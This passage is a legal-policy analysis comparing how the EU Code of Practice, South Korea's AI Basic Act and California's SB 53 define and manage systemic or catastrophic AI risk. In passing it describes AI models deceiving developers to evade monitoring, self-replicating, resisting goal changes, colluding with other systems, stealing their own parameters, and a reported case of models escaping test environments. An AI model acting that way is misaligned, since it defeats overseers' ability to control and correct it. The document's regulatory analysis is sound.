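The main objection is that ESM3 may not add much to the danger. Peppin and colleagues (2025), whom Qureshi and colleagues cite, think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk and point out that few robust models of that risk exist. An attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill, and has to avoid detection.

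Qureshi and colleagues reply with a chain of seven steps, from the intention to attack to the release of a pathogen, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. An example with invented percentages shows why this might matter. If an attacker had a 50% chance at each of seven independent steps, the chance of completing them all would be about 0.8%. Raising four of the steps to 75% would bring it to about 4%, five times as high. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective judgements based on the model's documentation, without any experiments, and that their chain compresses the practical obstacles into a single step.

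This evidence is probably too weak to show that ESM3 itself carries systemic risk. It better supports changing the language test so that the Commission can at least examine a biological model on its merits. Designation would come late for the smallest version of ESM3, because the usual safeguard is to restrict access to the model and people already have copies.

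## Which risks the EU Code of Practice treats as systemic

The AI Act requires providers of models in the systemic-risk category to assess and reduce those models' systemic risks, but it contains no binding list of them. A model that can program, give advice and hold long conversations could contribute to thousands of different harms, too many to examine. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, narrows the task by naming four risks that every signatory must assess. It also sets out a procedure for finding others.

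### A voluntary code with legal consequences

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Signing is voluntary. Companies must comply with the Act either way, and the Code is one way to show that they do. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

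Signing the Code has practical advantages. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will mainly check whether signatories follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way, such as by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. But adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's objectives, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces. A signatory can also withdraw at any time.

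The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list doesn't show which of the smaller firms also signed the safety chapter, which is optional for companies that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Mondaq reported that Meta refused to sign.

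### How a company finds its systemic risks

The procedure is in the first appendix of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company first lists the risks its model could pose under five headings from the Act's definition of systemic risk: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix's examples include major accidents, threats to critical infrastructure, discrimination, concentration of power, and risks to public mental health and "non-human welfare". The company also has to consider past incidents with similar models and any relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel.

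It then examines each risk on the list. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread across the value chain. These three essential characteristics repeat elements of the statutory definition.

Six other characteristics contribute to the decision. The examples in this table are invented.

| Contributing characteristic | Meaning | Example |
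|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows as models improve, or may first appear in the most capable ones | Better programming skills make a model more useful to a hacker |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with the model's reach | A slanted answer about a candidate reaches 50 million voters |
| High velocity | The harm can happen faster than anyone can respond | An automated attack gets into hundreds of networks overnight |
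| Compounding or cascading | One harm sets off others | A power cut stops payments and water pumps |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Repair takes extraordinary effort, or nobody can repair the damage | An engineered virus spreads among people |
| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events cause disproportionate harm | One person with a laptop closes a port |

Cascading effects are familiar from bank supervision, and several of these characteristics resemble the criteria that Hacker and colleagues would prefer to the Act's own. But the appendix doesn't weight the characteristics or specify how many a risk needs. Apparently, they also can't make up for a missing essential characteristic, so a harm that cascades and can't be reversed still wouldn't count as systemic if ordinary older models could cause it just as easily.

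The appendix also lists 37 possible sources of risk, such as the ability to evade human oversight, a tendency to hallucinate, and a large number of users. Some involve more than one model, including "colluding" with other AI systems. Signatories should therefore consider some of the failures involving several systems that the Act's test for classifying a model misses.

### The four risks every signatory must assess

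A company can't use the three essential characteristics to argue that any of these four risks is irrelevant to its model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.** The model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for example by making it significantly easier for a malicious person to develop, obtain or release them, or by making the result significantly worse.
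- **Loss of control.** People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The causes could include deception, self-replication, or a model's resistance to having its goals changed.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding security flaws automatically and writing the code to exploit them.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables someone to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions. Long conversations and influence that people can't detect are a particular concern.

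For weapons and cyberattacks, the main question is how much more an attacker could do with the model than without it. Loss of control can happen without an attacker, so a company needs different tests for it. A company could measure whether novices with the model plan a laboratory procedure better than novices with only a search engine, but that experiment wouldn't reveal whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

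Some of these risks overlap with national security, so the AI Office may not see all of a developer's test results. Signatories must give the office unredacted reports on their models, unless national-security laws that apply to them require redactions. For example, an American developer that tested its model against classified nuclear information might have to withhold the results.

### Two candidates: discrimination and emotional dependence

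Any other risk has to go through the full procedure. For example, employers across the EU might use recruitment software built on one model, and the model might mark down applicants with foreign names. Or millions of people might come to depend on a chatbot for company, and some of them might withdraw from their friends or become ill. Both risks would enter the procedure as good candidates, because the appendix's examples include non-discrimination and public mental health.

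| Test | Large-scale discrimination | Emotional dependence on chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Probably fails, since older models do the same | Arguable |
| Significant impact on the Union market | Passes if many employers use the software | Probably passes if the harm to public health is large enough |
| Spreads across the value chain | Passes, because every product inherits the bias | Passes only if the model itself encourages dependence |
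| Contributing characteristics | Reach, asymmetry | Reach, perhaps capability; deaths are irreversible |

Discrimination probably doesn't meet the first condition for a systemic risk. The appendix lists "discriminatory bias" as a source of systemic risk, but a source is only a reason to look for a risk. That could change if a new ability made discrimination worse. For example, an advanced model might run an employer's whole hiring process by itself and infer from applicants' writing which of them have a chronic illness.

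Emotional dependence is more likely to qualify as a systemic risk. A model that keeps track of months of conversation and responds convincingly to a user's mood may well create stronger attachments than earlier models did. But people also became attached to companion apps that ran on much weaker models. A company would need evidence that the risk is significantly higher with the most advanced models, and comparing users of newer and older models would be a sensible way to get it.

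Whether the attachment passes the value-chain test depends on its cause. If training has made the model flatter people, every companion app built on it will do the same. If the cause is one app's cartoon character and its daily "I miss you" notifications, the problem is specific to that system. The chapter applies to models, but developers must consider the systems they can reasonably expect others to build.

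Developers could also have to assess dependence if it results from harmful manipulation. Training a chatbot to exploit loneliness so that millions of users keep talking and paying would arguably qualify. Dependence wouldn't qualify if people merely enjoy talking to the chatbot, because nobody is strategically distorting their beliefs or behaviour.

The company makes these judgements first, and it saves work by leaving a risk out. But it has to describe its procedure in its report on the model, so the AI Office can object. Companion chatbots may get more attention. Uuk reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents commercial and other interests, discussed them in November 2026 as a possible subject for its advice.

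### The dispute over fundamental rights

The second draft of the Code included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider, alongside other risks to fundamental rights. The third draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, while the final chapter has ten.

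Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to Virkkunen in March 2025. They argued that legislators had meant providers of the most powerful models to deal with risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and that a voluntary code couldn't narrow a law. Recital 110 of the Act gives their argument some support because it includes discrimination as an example of systemic risk, and the Code cites that recital as one basis for its four compulsory risks.

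The drafters' case for the shorter list depends on the word "specific" in the definition of systemic risk. In a statement accompanying the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter called the requirement that a risk be "specific" the core of the definition, and asked the Commission to confirm that the duties cover only risks that meet it. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. Defenders of the shorter list can add that equality law and the rules for high-risk systems already address biased hiring software.

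Discrimination also poses a practical difficulty. For each compulsory risk, a company has to define measurable levels based on the model's capabilities. This works for hacking, because a model can get better at it. Levels are much harder to define for discrimination, which is usually a fault and may decrease as the model improves.

The drafters probably have the better argument about the definition, but their list doesn't apply it consistently. Older models can also write propaganda and tailor it to individual readers, yet harmful manipulation stayed on the compulsory list. If the drafters kept it because advanced models make manipulation significantly worse, a company should have to check for the same effect on discrimination before ruling it out. The final text goes some way towards this by requiring signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights when they compile their own lists,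 but they can conclude that none of these risks is systemic.

### Risk tiers and the decision to go ahead

A company that signs the code writes a Safety and Security Framework, in which it explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it divides possible model capabilities into tiers. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model hasn't reached. The company also describes the safeguards for each tier and estimates when it will have a model that reaches the next one. For other systemic risks, it can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

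Suppose a developer's upper tier for cyber offence starts at completing 50% of a set of realistic network attacks without help, and its new model completes 42%. The developer has to add a safety margin, because the tests may not have shown everything the model can do, or the model may improve afterwards. A margin of ten percentage points raises the result to 52%, so the developer treats the model as having reached the tier and needs the stronger safeguards.

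The developer can go ahead if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict the model or keep it off the market, improve its safeguards and repeat the assessment. Under the Code, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, but must justify its decision. It may express a risk as a probability and a sum of money, or just as "moderate".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a published example. It summarizes the company's framework under the Code and also serves as the document that California's frontier AI law requires. OpenAI (2026) says that its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, remains the foundation for how it defines and manages the most serious risks.

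The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could create new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. The framework sets levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not for persuasion. The Code requires tiers for harmful manipulation, so following the framework alone wouldn't satisfy it.

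METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer, and companies can use it as a template.

The developer's own staff therefore set the tiers, test the model and decide whether to release it, but the Code places some checks on them. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company can't find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. Under the chapter's scheme for dividing responsibility, at least one senior executive who doesn't also run research or products is in charge of monitoring risk. This part of the Code was unclear enough that the European Commission published a separate report on it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

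Uuk describes an open letter in which several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results. That seems reasonable, because a regulator can't tell from a well-written framework whether the company's 42% figure was accurate.

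Signatories also have to assess risk during development. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported late in 2026 that the Commission was planning formal proceedings over models that had broken out of test environments. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act has exemptions for research. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information.

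### Reporting deadlines, including for a single death

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. The Code gives signatories a deadline for each type of incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
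| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model's parameters, even by the model itself | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Most of these deadlines match those for high-risk systems, but the Code adds a separate one for cybersecurity breaches. A company must also report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm. It must update its report on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

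A single death is enough to require a report, even if it involves none of the four compulsory risks. Suppose a man kills himself on 1 March after months of conversations with a chatbot. On 10 April a newspaper publishes the conversations, and the developer realises that its model probably contributed. Its first report is due by 20 April. Signatories must look for incidents in sources such as media and police reports. They must also make it easier for companies that build on their models to report incidents, so the AI Office could learn of a death linked to a small companion app through the developer of the underlying model.

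The developer doesn't have to decide whether the death shows a systemic risk before reporting it. But it has to investigate the cause and use what it learns in its risk assessment. If several similar deaths followed the release of a more capable model, the developer would find it much harder to argue that emotional dependence isn't a systemic risk.

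## South Korea: life, physical safety and a separate test for very large models

South Korea's AI Basic Act regulates both AI in sensitive fields and very large models to protect human life, physical safety and basic rights. (Some English translations use "bodily safety" or "fundamental rights" for the same Korean words.) The Act has no separate definition of systemic risk. Its full title is the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust. It became law on 21 January 2025 and has applied since 22 January 2026.

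The Act leaves many details to an Enforcement Decree, a regulation that the president signed on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. Companies therefore had the final text for one day before the rules took effect, though they had been able to read drafts since September 2025.

The Act is also an industrial policy. Its stated purposes include strengthening national competitiveness, and it has 17 articles on developing the industry and 10 on ethics and trust, according to the contents list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). Yang (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, describes the Act as a mixture of the European model, which emphasises rights, and the American model, which promotes industry, with somewhat more weight on promotion. The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications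 technology) is responsible for both the industry provisions and those on ethics and trust.

### High-impact AI

The translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* lists ten fields in which an AI system can be high-impact:

- energy supply
- the production of drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices, including digital ones
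- nuclear materials and facilities
- the analysis of faces, fingerprints and other biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as those about jobs and loans
- the operation of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as whether someone qualifies for a service
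- the assessment of pupils up to secondary school

Being in one of these fields isn't enough. The system must also have the potential to significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights. The Act gives no number of people or amount of damage for "significantly", so a system that endangers one patient at a time can qualify. Here is how the two conditions would probably apply to some invented products:

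| Product | Listed field? | Significant effect? | High-impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that looks for tumours in chest scans | Yes, medical devices | Yes, a missed tumour can kill | Yes |
| App that books hospital appointments | Arguably, health care services | Probably not | Probably not |
| Software that ranks job applicants | Yes, judgements about jobs | Yes, on their rights | Yes |
| Face recognition that looks for known shoplifters in a supermarket | Probably not, unless the police use it | Possibly | Probably not |
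| Companion chatbot | No | Possibly, on a vulnerable user | No |

The list mixes physical danger with threats to people's rights, as the EU's list of high-risk uses does. Some of its fields are quite narrow. AI that controls the treatment of drinking water is clearly covered, but AI that controls the valves in a city's water mains might not be, because the water has already been produced by that stage. The field for judgements about rights and obligations is much broader. Jobs and loans are only examples, so it could well cover an insurer's use of AI to reject claims.

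The government can add fields by decree if they significantly affect the same three interests. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticises the ministry for deliberately adding none when it prepared the Enforcement Decree. A new use can therefore be as dangerous as the listed ones and still be outside the category until the government adds its field.

A company must check whether its product is high-impact before offering it. If it isn't sure, it can ask the minister for confirmation and send supporting documents, such as an overview of the service, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final rules. The request is optional, so companies normally classify their own products.

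If the product is high-impact, the company has to tell users in advance that it relies on such AI. It must also:

1. have a plan for managing the risks
2. have a plan for explaining the AI's results
3. protect users
4. put people in charge of supervising the AI
5. keep documents on all of this for five years

The company must publish the main points of both plans, its user protection measures, and the names and contact details of the people who supervise the AI, but it may leave out trade secrets. Cooley, another law firm, adds that the explanation should include the main criteria behind a result and a summary of the training data.

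Under the Act, companies only have to make an effort to assess a product's impact on fundamental rights. Public bodies give priority to products that have had such an assessment, so companies that want government contracts have a reason to do one. In its November 2025 draft, the Ministry of Science and ICT proposed that, for regulated products, compliance with sector laws, such as the one on digital medical products, would count as compliance with the corresponding duties in the Act. The maker of the scan software would then not have to do the same work twice.

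### Safety duties for very large models

Article 32 of the Act contains separate safety duties for AI trained with a very large amount of compute. Commentators call it "high-performance" or "large-scale" AI. Under the final Enforcement Decree, as Shin & Kim summarise it, the duties apply only if the AI meets all three of these conditions:

1. Its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP.
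2. It uses cutting-edge AI technology.
3. It is likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights.

(Both IAPP and the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* mistakenly give the first condition in operations per second.)

South Korea's compute threshold is ten times the EU's and, unlike the EU's, doesn't create a presumption when a model exceeds it. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP could leave the category once its technology is no longer cutting-edge, although the Decree, as summarised, gives no test for when that happens. A model below the threshold is outside the category even if it is the best in the world.

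The third condition mentions only fundamental rights in Shin & Kim's summary and in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. A threat to people's lives presumably counts too, since the right to life is a fundamental right. The protected interests are therefore much the same as for high-impact AI, but the effect has to be widespread as well as significant. The word "widespread" covers most of what the EU sets out in a four-part definition of systemic risk.

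A company whose AI meets the conditions must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life cycle, set up a risk management system, and send the results to the minister. Article 32 does not list specific risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control, so each developer must decide which risks to examine. The Stimson Center notes that the same system can have both sets of duties. A hospital product built on a model of this size would be one example.

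It is less clear which companies have the risk-management duties. Training compute is a property of a model, but the Korean definitions refer to AI systems. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, read the duties as covering both the developers of general-purpose models and the companies that build products on them. If fifty Korean firms build on one American model, most couldn't assess how it was trained, and it would make little sense for each of them to try.

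The ministry doesn't appear to have named any model that meets the conditions. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no Korean or foreign model then met the compute standard, but that the government expected some to meet it soon. The duties don't depend on a public list, so a model could be covered today without having been named.

Any covered model is probably foreign. Schwab and colleagues chose South Korea as one of the jurisdictions where, according to published estimates, no local developer had trained a general-purpose model at the scale of California's 10^26 threshold by 30 July 2026. Foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if they had more than any of the following: 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in total revenue in the previous year, 10 billion won in AI revenue, or an average of one million Korean users a day over the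 last three months of that year. The representative's tasks include submitting the safety results for very large AI.

### Defence and national security

The Act exempts AI for national-security purposes, as Cooley notes, and also exempts military systems. The Act leaves the details to presidential decree. As in the EU, the exemption presumably doesn't cover a general-purpose model that a company also sells to civilian customers.

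If a model meets the conditions of Article 32 and is good at breaking into computer networks, its developer must assess that risk. But the Act has no category for threats to the state. An attack on the power grid matters under Article 32 because a blackout can harm people's lives and rights, so the developer would have to describe the danger in those terms.

In South Korean politics, national security is also an argument for building advanced AI. In September 2026, while executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower progress, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon wrote that South Korea could not risk slowing down. The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026) reports his view that countries without frontier models could fall behind in national security as well as industry. He also said that safety work should keep pace with development.

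### Small fines and a grace period

The ministry can impose an administrative fine of up to 30 million won (about $21,000) on a company that doesn't tell users about the AI, doesn't appoint a required representative, disobeys a corrective order or refuses an inspection. For a foreign company with 10 billion won in AI revenue, the maximum fine is 0.3% of that revenue. The fine is trivial for the largest developers, whereas the EU can fine them 3% of their worldwide turnover.

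For some breaches, such as selling high-impact AI without a plan for managing the risks, the ministry first orders the company to correct the problem and can fine it only if it doesn't comply. According to Cooley, the ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, and a company with a million Korean users would lose far more from a suspension than from the fine.

The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least one year, during which the duties already apply but it will generally not impose fines or open investigations. It makes exceptions for serious social harm, such as a death or a violation of human rights, so it could investigate if someone died after months of conversations with a companion chatbot. The chatbot still wouldn't be high-impact AI, so unless it ran on a model covered by Article 32, the ministry might find only that the company had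 failed to tell users they were talking to a machine.

### What companies and campaigners object to

Companies most often complain that the rules are vague. Jeon (2025), in *AI기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향*, reports fears that the high-impact AI category could apply very widely because its scope is unclear. This concern seems fair for the field on rights and obligations, but less so for nuclear plants. BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 시행령(안)* (2025), a software industry submission, asks for more detailed rules so that companies can predict what compliance requires.

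CCIA (2025), which also represents technology companies, wanted the Decree to separate the duties of a system's developer from those of a company that builds the system into a service. It also wanted the Decree to specify who is liable when that company substantially modifies a general-purpose system for a high-impact use the developer hadn't intended.

A second complaint concerns paperwork. Kim and Omar (2025) argue in *통합적 접근의 명암* that the compute threshold, the labelling rules and the high-impact category add administrative work without making companies more accountable. The English version of their report, ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), proposes testing whether systems achieve the desired results instead of requiring "box-ticking paperwork". It also recommends dropping the revenue and user thresholds for foreign companies and applying stricter oversight only to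 high-impact systems, wherever the provider is based.

Paperwork is a particular problem for start-ups because much of the cost is fixed. A firm with five employees that sells hiring software has to write the same kinds of plans and keep the same files as a firm with five thousand. But the Act provides special support for small businesses, and such a firm is unlikely to face a fine this year unless it does serious harm.

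The government has responded mainly with guidance and leniency. It describes its approach as "minimum regulation", has published guidelines on each set of duties, and runs a help desk that answers questions about individual cases. But it refused to suspend the duties. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry would keep the Decree largely as drafted and enforce it flexibly.

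Civil-society groups object that the rules don't protect people enough. In the *Korea CSO Joint Statement*, they urged the government to accept the recommendations of the National Human Rights Commission, which had found that the draft Decree needed substantial revision to protect human rights.

The definition of a user supports the campaigners' point. The Act puts duties on companies that provide AI products or services, and a user is someone who receives one. Suppose an employer buys software and uses it to reject a job applicant. The employer probably counts as a user, because it isn't providing an AI service to anyone, so the duties for high-impact AI fall on the vendor. The vendor has to notify its users, which means the employer, so the applicant may never learn that AI was involved, even though her rights are at stake. CCIA also found the definition confusing, but it wanted the opposite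 result from the campaigners. It wanted "user" to mean only the final recipient of the product, so that companies building AI into their own services would have duties of their own. This would clarify those companies' position but might not help the applicant.

The ministry kept the draft largely unchanged, which suggests that the campaigners won few concessions. An amendment to the Decree for July 2026 covers vulnerable groups, but mainly their access to AI. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the Act defines these groups as people who have difficulty using AI products and gives them a say in policy. The amendment adds jobseekers, farmers and women returning to work, among others. Jobseekers could therefore get a say in AI policy without gaining a right to know which software rejected them.

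In August 2026 the government also approved national ethics principles, which include safety, fairness and clear responsibility for harm. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's new AI ethics principles spark industry concerns over data disclosure* (2026) reports that the principles are voluntary and carry no penalties. But some companies worried that the passage on disclosing training data could influence future laws.

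### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues compared South Korea with nineteen other "AI middle powers", their term for jurisdictions that influence how AI is used and regulated but have no frontier developer. The group includes the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. They looked in each jurisdiction for rules that require someone to assess the systemic risks of general-purpose AI.

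A rule counted only if it concerned risk to a system, a sector or society, rather than to a single deployment, decision or person. The harm also had to be capable of disrupting a sector or plausibly leading to what the OECD calls a serious AI incident or disaster. The duty could fall on a developer, a company using the AI, or a public authority watching the market. For example, a duty to review the risks of general-purpose AI across all hospitals could count, but a duty to check whether one hospital's software might misread a scan wouldn't.

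Schwab and colleagues report that sixteen of the twenty have at least one such provision. Their results table shows only fifteen, unless one counts Germany, which has no provision of its own but is bound by EU law. The number is also a poor measure of how strict the rules are. It includes bills in Chile and Nigeria that haven't passed, and under 46% of the provisions, a public authority makes the assessment, not a company. Fewer than a quarter require whoever makes the assessment to share it with a named authority.

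Only four of the twenty have made any of this binding law: South Korea, Brazil, Australia and the EU. The binding rules in Brazil and Australia don't apply to model developers, so only the EU and South Korea have binding duties for providers across the whole economy. South Korea has five binding provisions and the EU has one, but Schwab and colleagues generally counted one provision per section of a law and warn that the totals don't measure strength. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, for example, contains several demanding duties.

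South Korea therefore counts as having rules on systemic risk, although its Act doesn't define the term. Schwab and colleagues classified its provisions under general risks, critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, and found no mention of weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. They used AI-assisted translations of the Korean texts, which they checked, and excluded defence and national-security rules from the study. They also found that South Korea's AI safety institute, like its counterparts in the other countries studied, has no enforcement powers.

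## California, New York and Illinois: catastrophe defined by deaths and dollars

Some US states specify in statute how many people a harm must kill, or how much it must cost, to count as catastrophic. The EU and South Korea regulate very large models without setting such thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first of the state laws. New York and Illinois followed, and some federal bills borrow the definitions.

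SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk", follow that framework, and report certain incidents to the state. Nearly all these duties depend on what "catastrophic risk" covers.

### What counts as catastrophic

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, gives the full definition. A risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

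1. It is foreseeable and material.
2. A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
3. The harm kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes property damage or losses above $1 billion.
4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model does at least one of the following:
   - gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
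   - carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
   - evades the control of its developer or user

The death and dollar thresholds set how severe the harm must be, but not how likely. Suppose model A has a one-in-ten chance of killing 40 people, and model B has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing 5,000. The expected number of deaths is 4 for A and 0.5 for B. But only B can pose a catastrophic risk, because 40 deaths is below the threshold. Whether B does pose one depends on whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance is "material", which the statute doesn't define.

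California's second condition covers earlier stages of a model's life than the EU's rules for general-purpose models, whose definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research before release. Under California's law, a developer can create a catastrophic risk just by storing a model badly, if a thief could use it to build a weapon. Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

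The third condition counts people killed or seriously injured, though summaries often leave out the injuries. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), for example, describes catastrophic risks as events "causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". An explosion that killed 20 people and seriously injured 31 would presumably meet the condition, since it harmed 51.

Property can be tangible or intangible, so stolen money or destroyed data should count, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't. If an attack on a payment company destroyed $200 million of equipment and data, and the company's shares then lost $5 billion in value, only the $200 million would count.

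The definition covers a model that gives a person expert-level help with weapons, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without human oversight. If a criminal used a model to write the code for an attack on a power grid and supervised each step, the attack would fall outside the definition even if 60 people died. The EU's Code of Practice is mainly concerned with this case, in which a model makes a human attacker more capable.

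The list also omits ordinary malfunctions. Suppose an update breaks a model that hundreds of hospitals use to calculate doses, and 200 patients die on the same day. The model didn't build a weapon or evade anyone's control, and a calculation error isn't murder or assault, which generally require intent or something close to it. The deaths would therefore not be a catastrophe under SB 53, although they would be a clear example of systemic risk in the general sense.

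### Three exclusions

The statute excludes three kinds of risk even if they meet the conditions.

The most important exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a general-purpose model). A model that repeats a dangerous recipe from a chemistry textbook adds little to what a library offers, but one that works out why an amateur's attempt failed and explains how to fix it adds much more. The difficult cases are in between, such as when each fact is public but only the model puts them together. The phrase "substantially similar form" suggests that the exclusion doesn't cover the combination, because nobody could find it in that form elsewhere.

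The second exclusion is for lawful activity by the federal government. If the armed forces used a frontier model in a lawful strike that killed more than 50 people, the developer wouldn't have to treat this as a catastrophic risk. States already have limited power over national defence. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

The law also excludes harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. This seems redundant, since material contribution is already required, but it may reassure developers whose models are a minor part of someone else's product.

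### Compute and revenue

Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in South Korea. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

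Compute is a rough sign of what a model might be able to do, while revenue is a rough sign of how much paperwork a company can afford. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $80 million is a frontier developer but not a large one, however dangerous its model. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue and a small model for predicting sales is neither. Because affiliates' revenue counts, an AI laboratory owned by a car maker could qualify as large because of its parent's car sales.

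All frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. They may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must have a framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments. The state sets the number of victims that makes a risk catastrophic, but each large developer sets its own thresholds for deciding which model capabilities could pose such a risk.

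The civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation also applies only to large developers. For a company that barely passes the revenue test, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The start-up in the example has to report incidents, but the statute sets no such penalty for failing to do so.

Business groups objected to the revenue test. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill's 5 September 2025 version, quotes a letter in which the state's Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet argued that the law should focus on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They cited Newsom's expert group on frontier AI, which had warned that small companies can build influential and risky models and gave DeepSeek as an example. The groups were right that revenue isn't evidence of safety, but they overstated the gap in coverage by writing that the bill covered models only if their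 developer earned at least $500 million. Smaller frontier developers still have the basic duties.

The legislature seems to have accepted this in part. In SB 53's findings, it acknowledges that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may need further legislation. From 1 January 2027 at the latest, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of both kinds of developer. It can't change them itself, and the definition of catastrophic risk isn't among those it must review.

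A company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because the definition is based on the compute the company itself has used or intends to use. The business groups wanted a clearer rule for the original developer too, so that it wouldn't be responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified.

### Incidents that a developer must report

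A critical safety incident can be much smaller than a catastrophe.

| What happens | Least harm needed |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or removes them | One death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Some harm, though it is unclear how much |
| Someone loses control of a frontier model | One death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the behaviour must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

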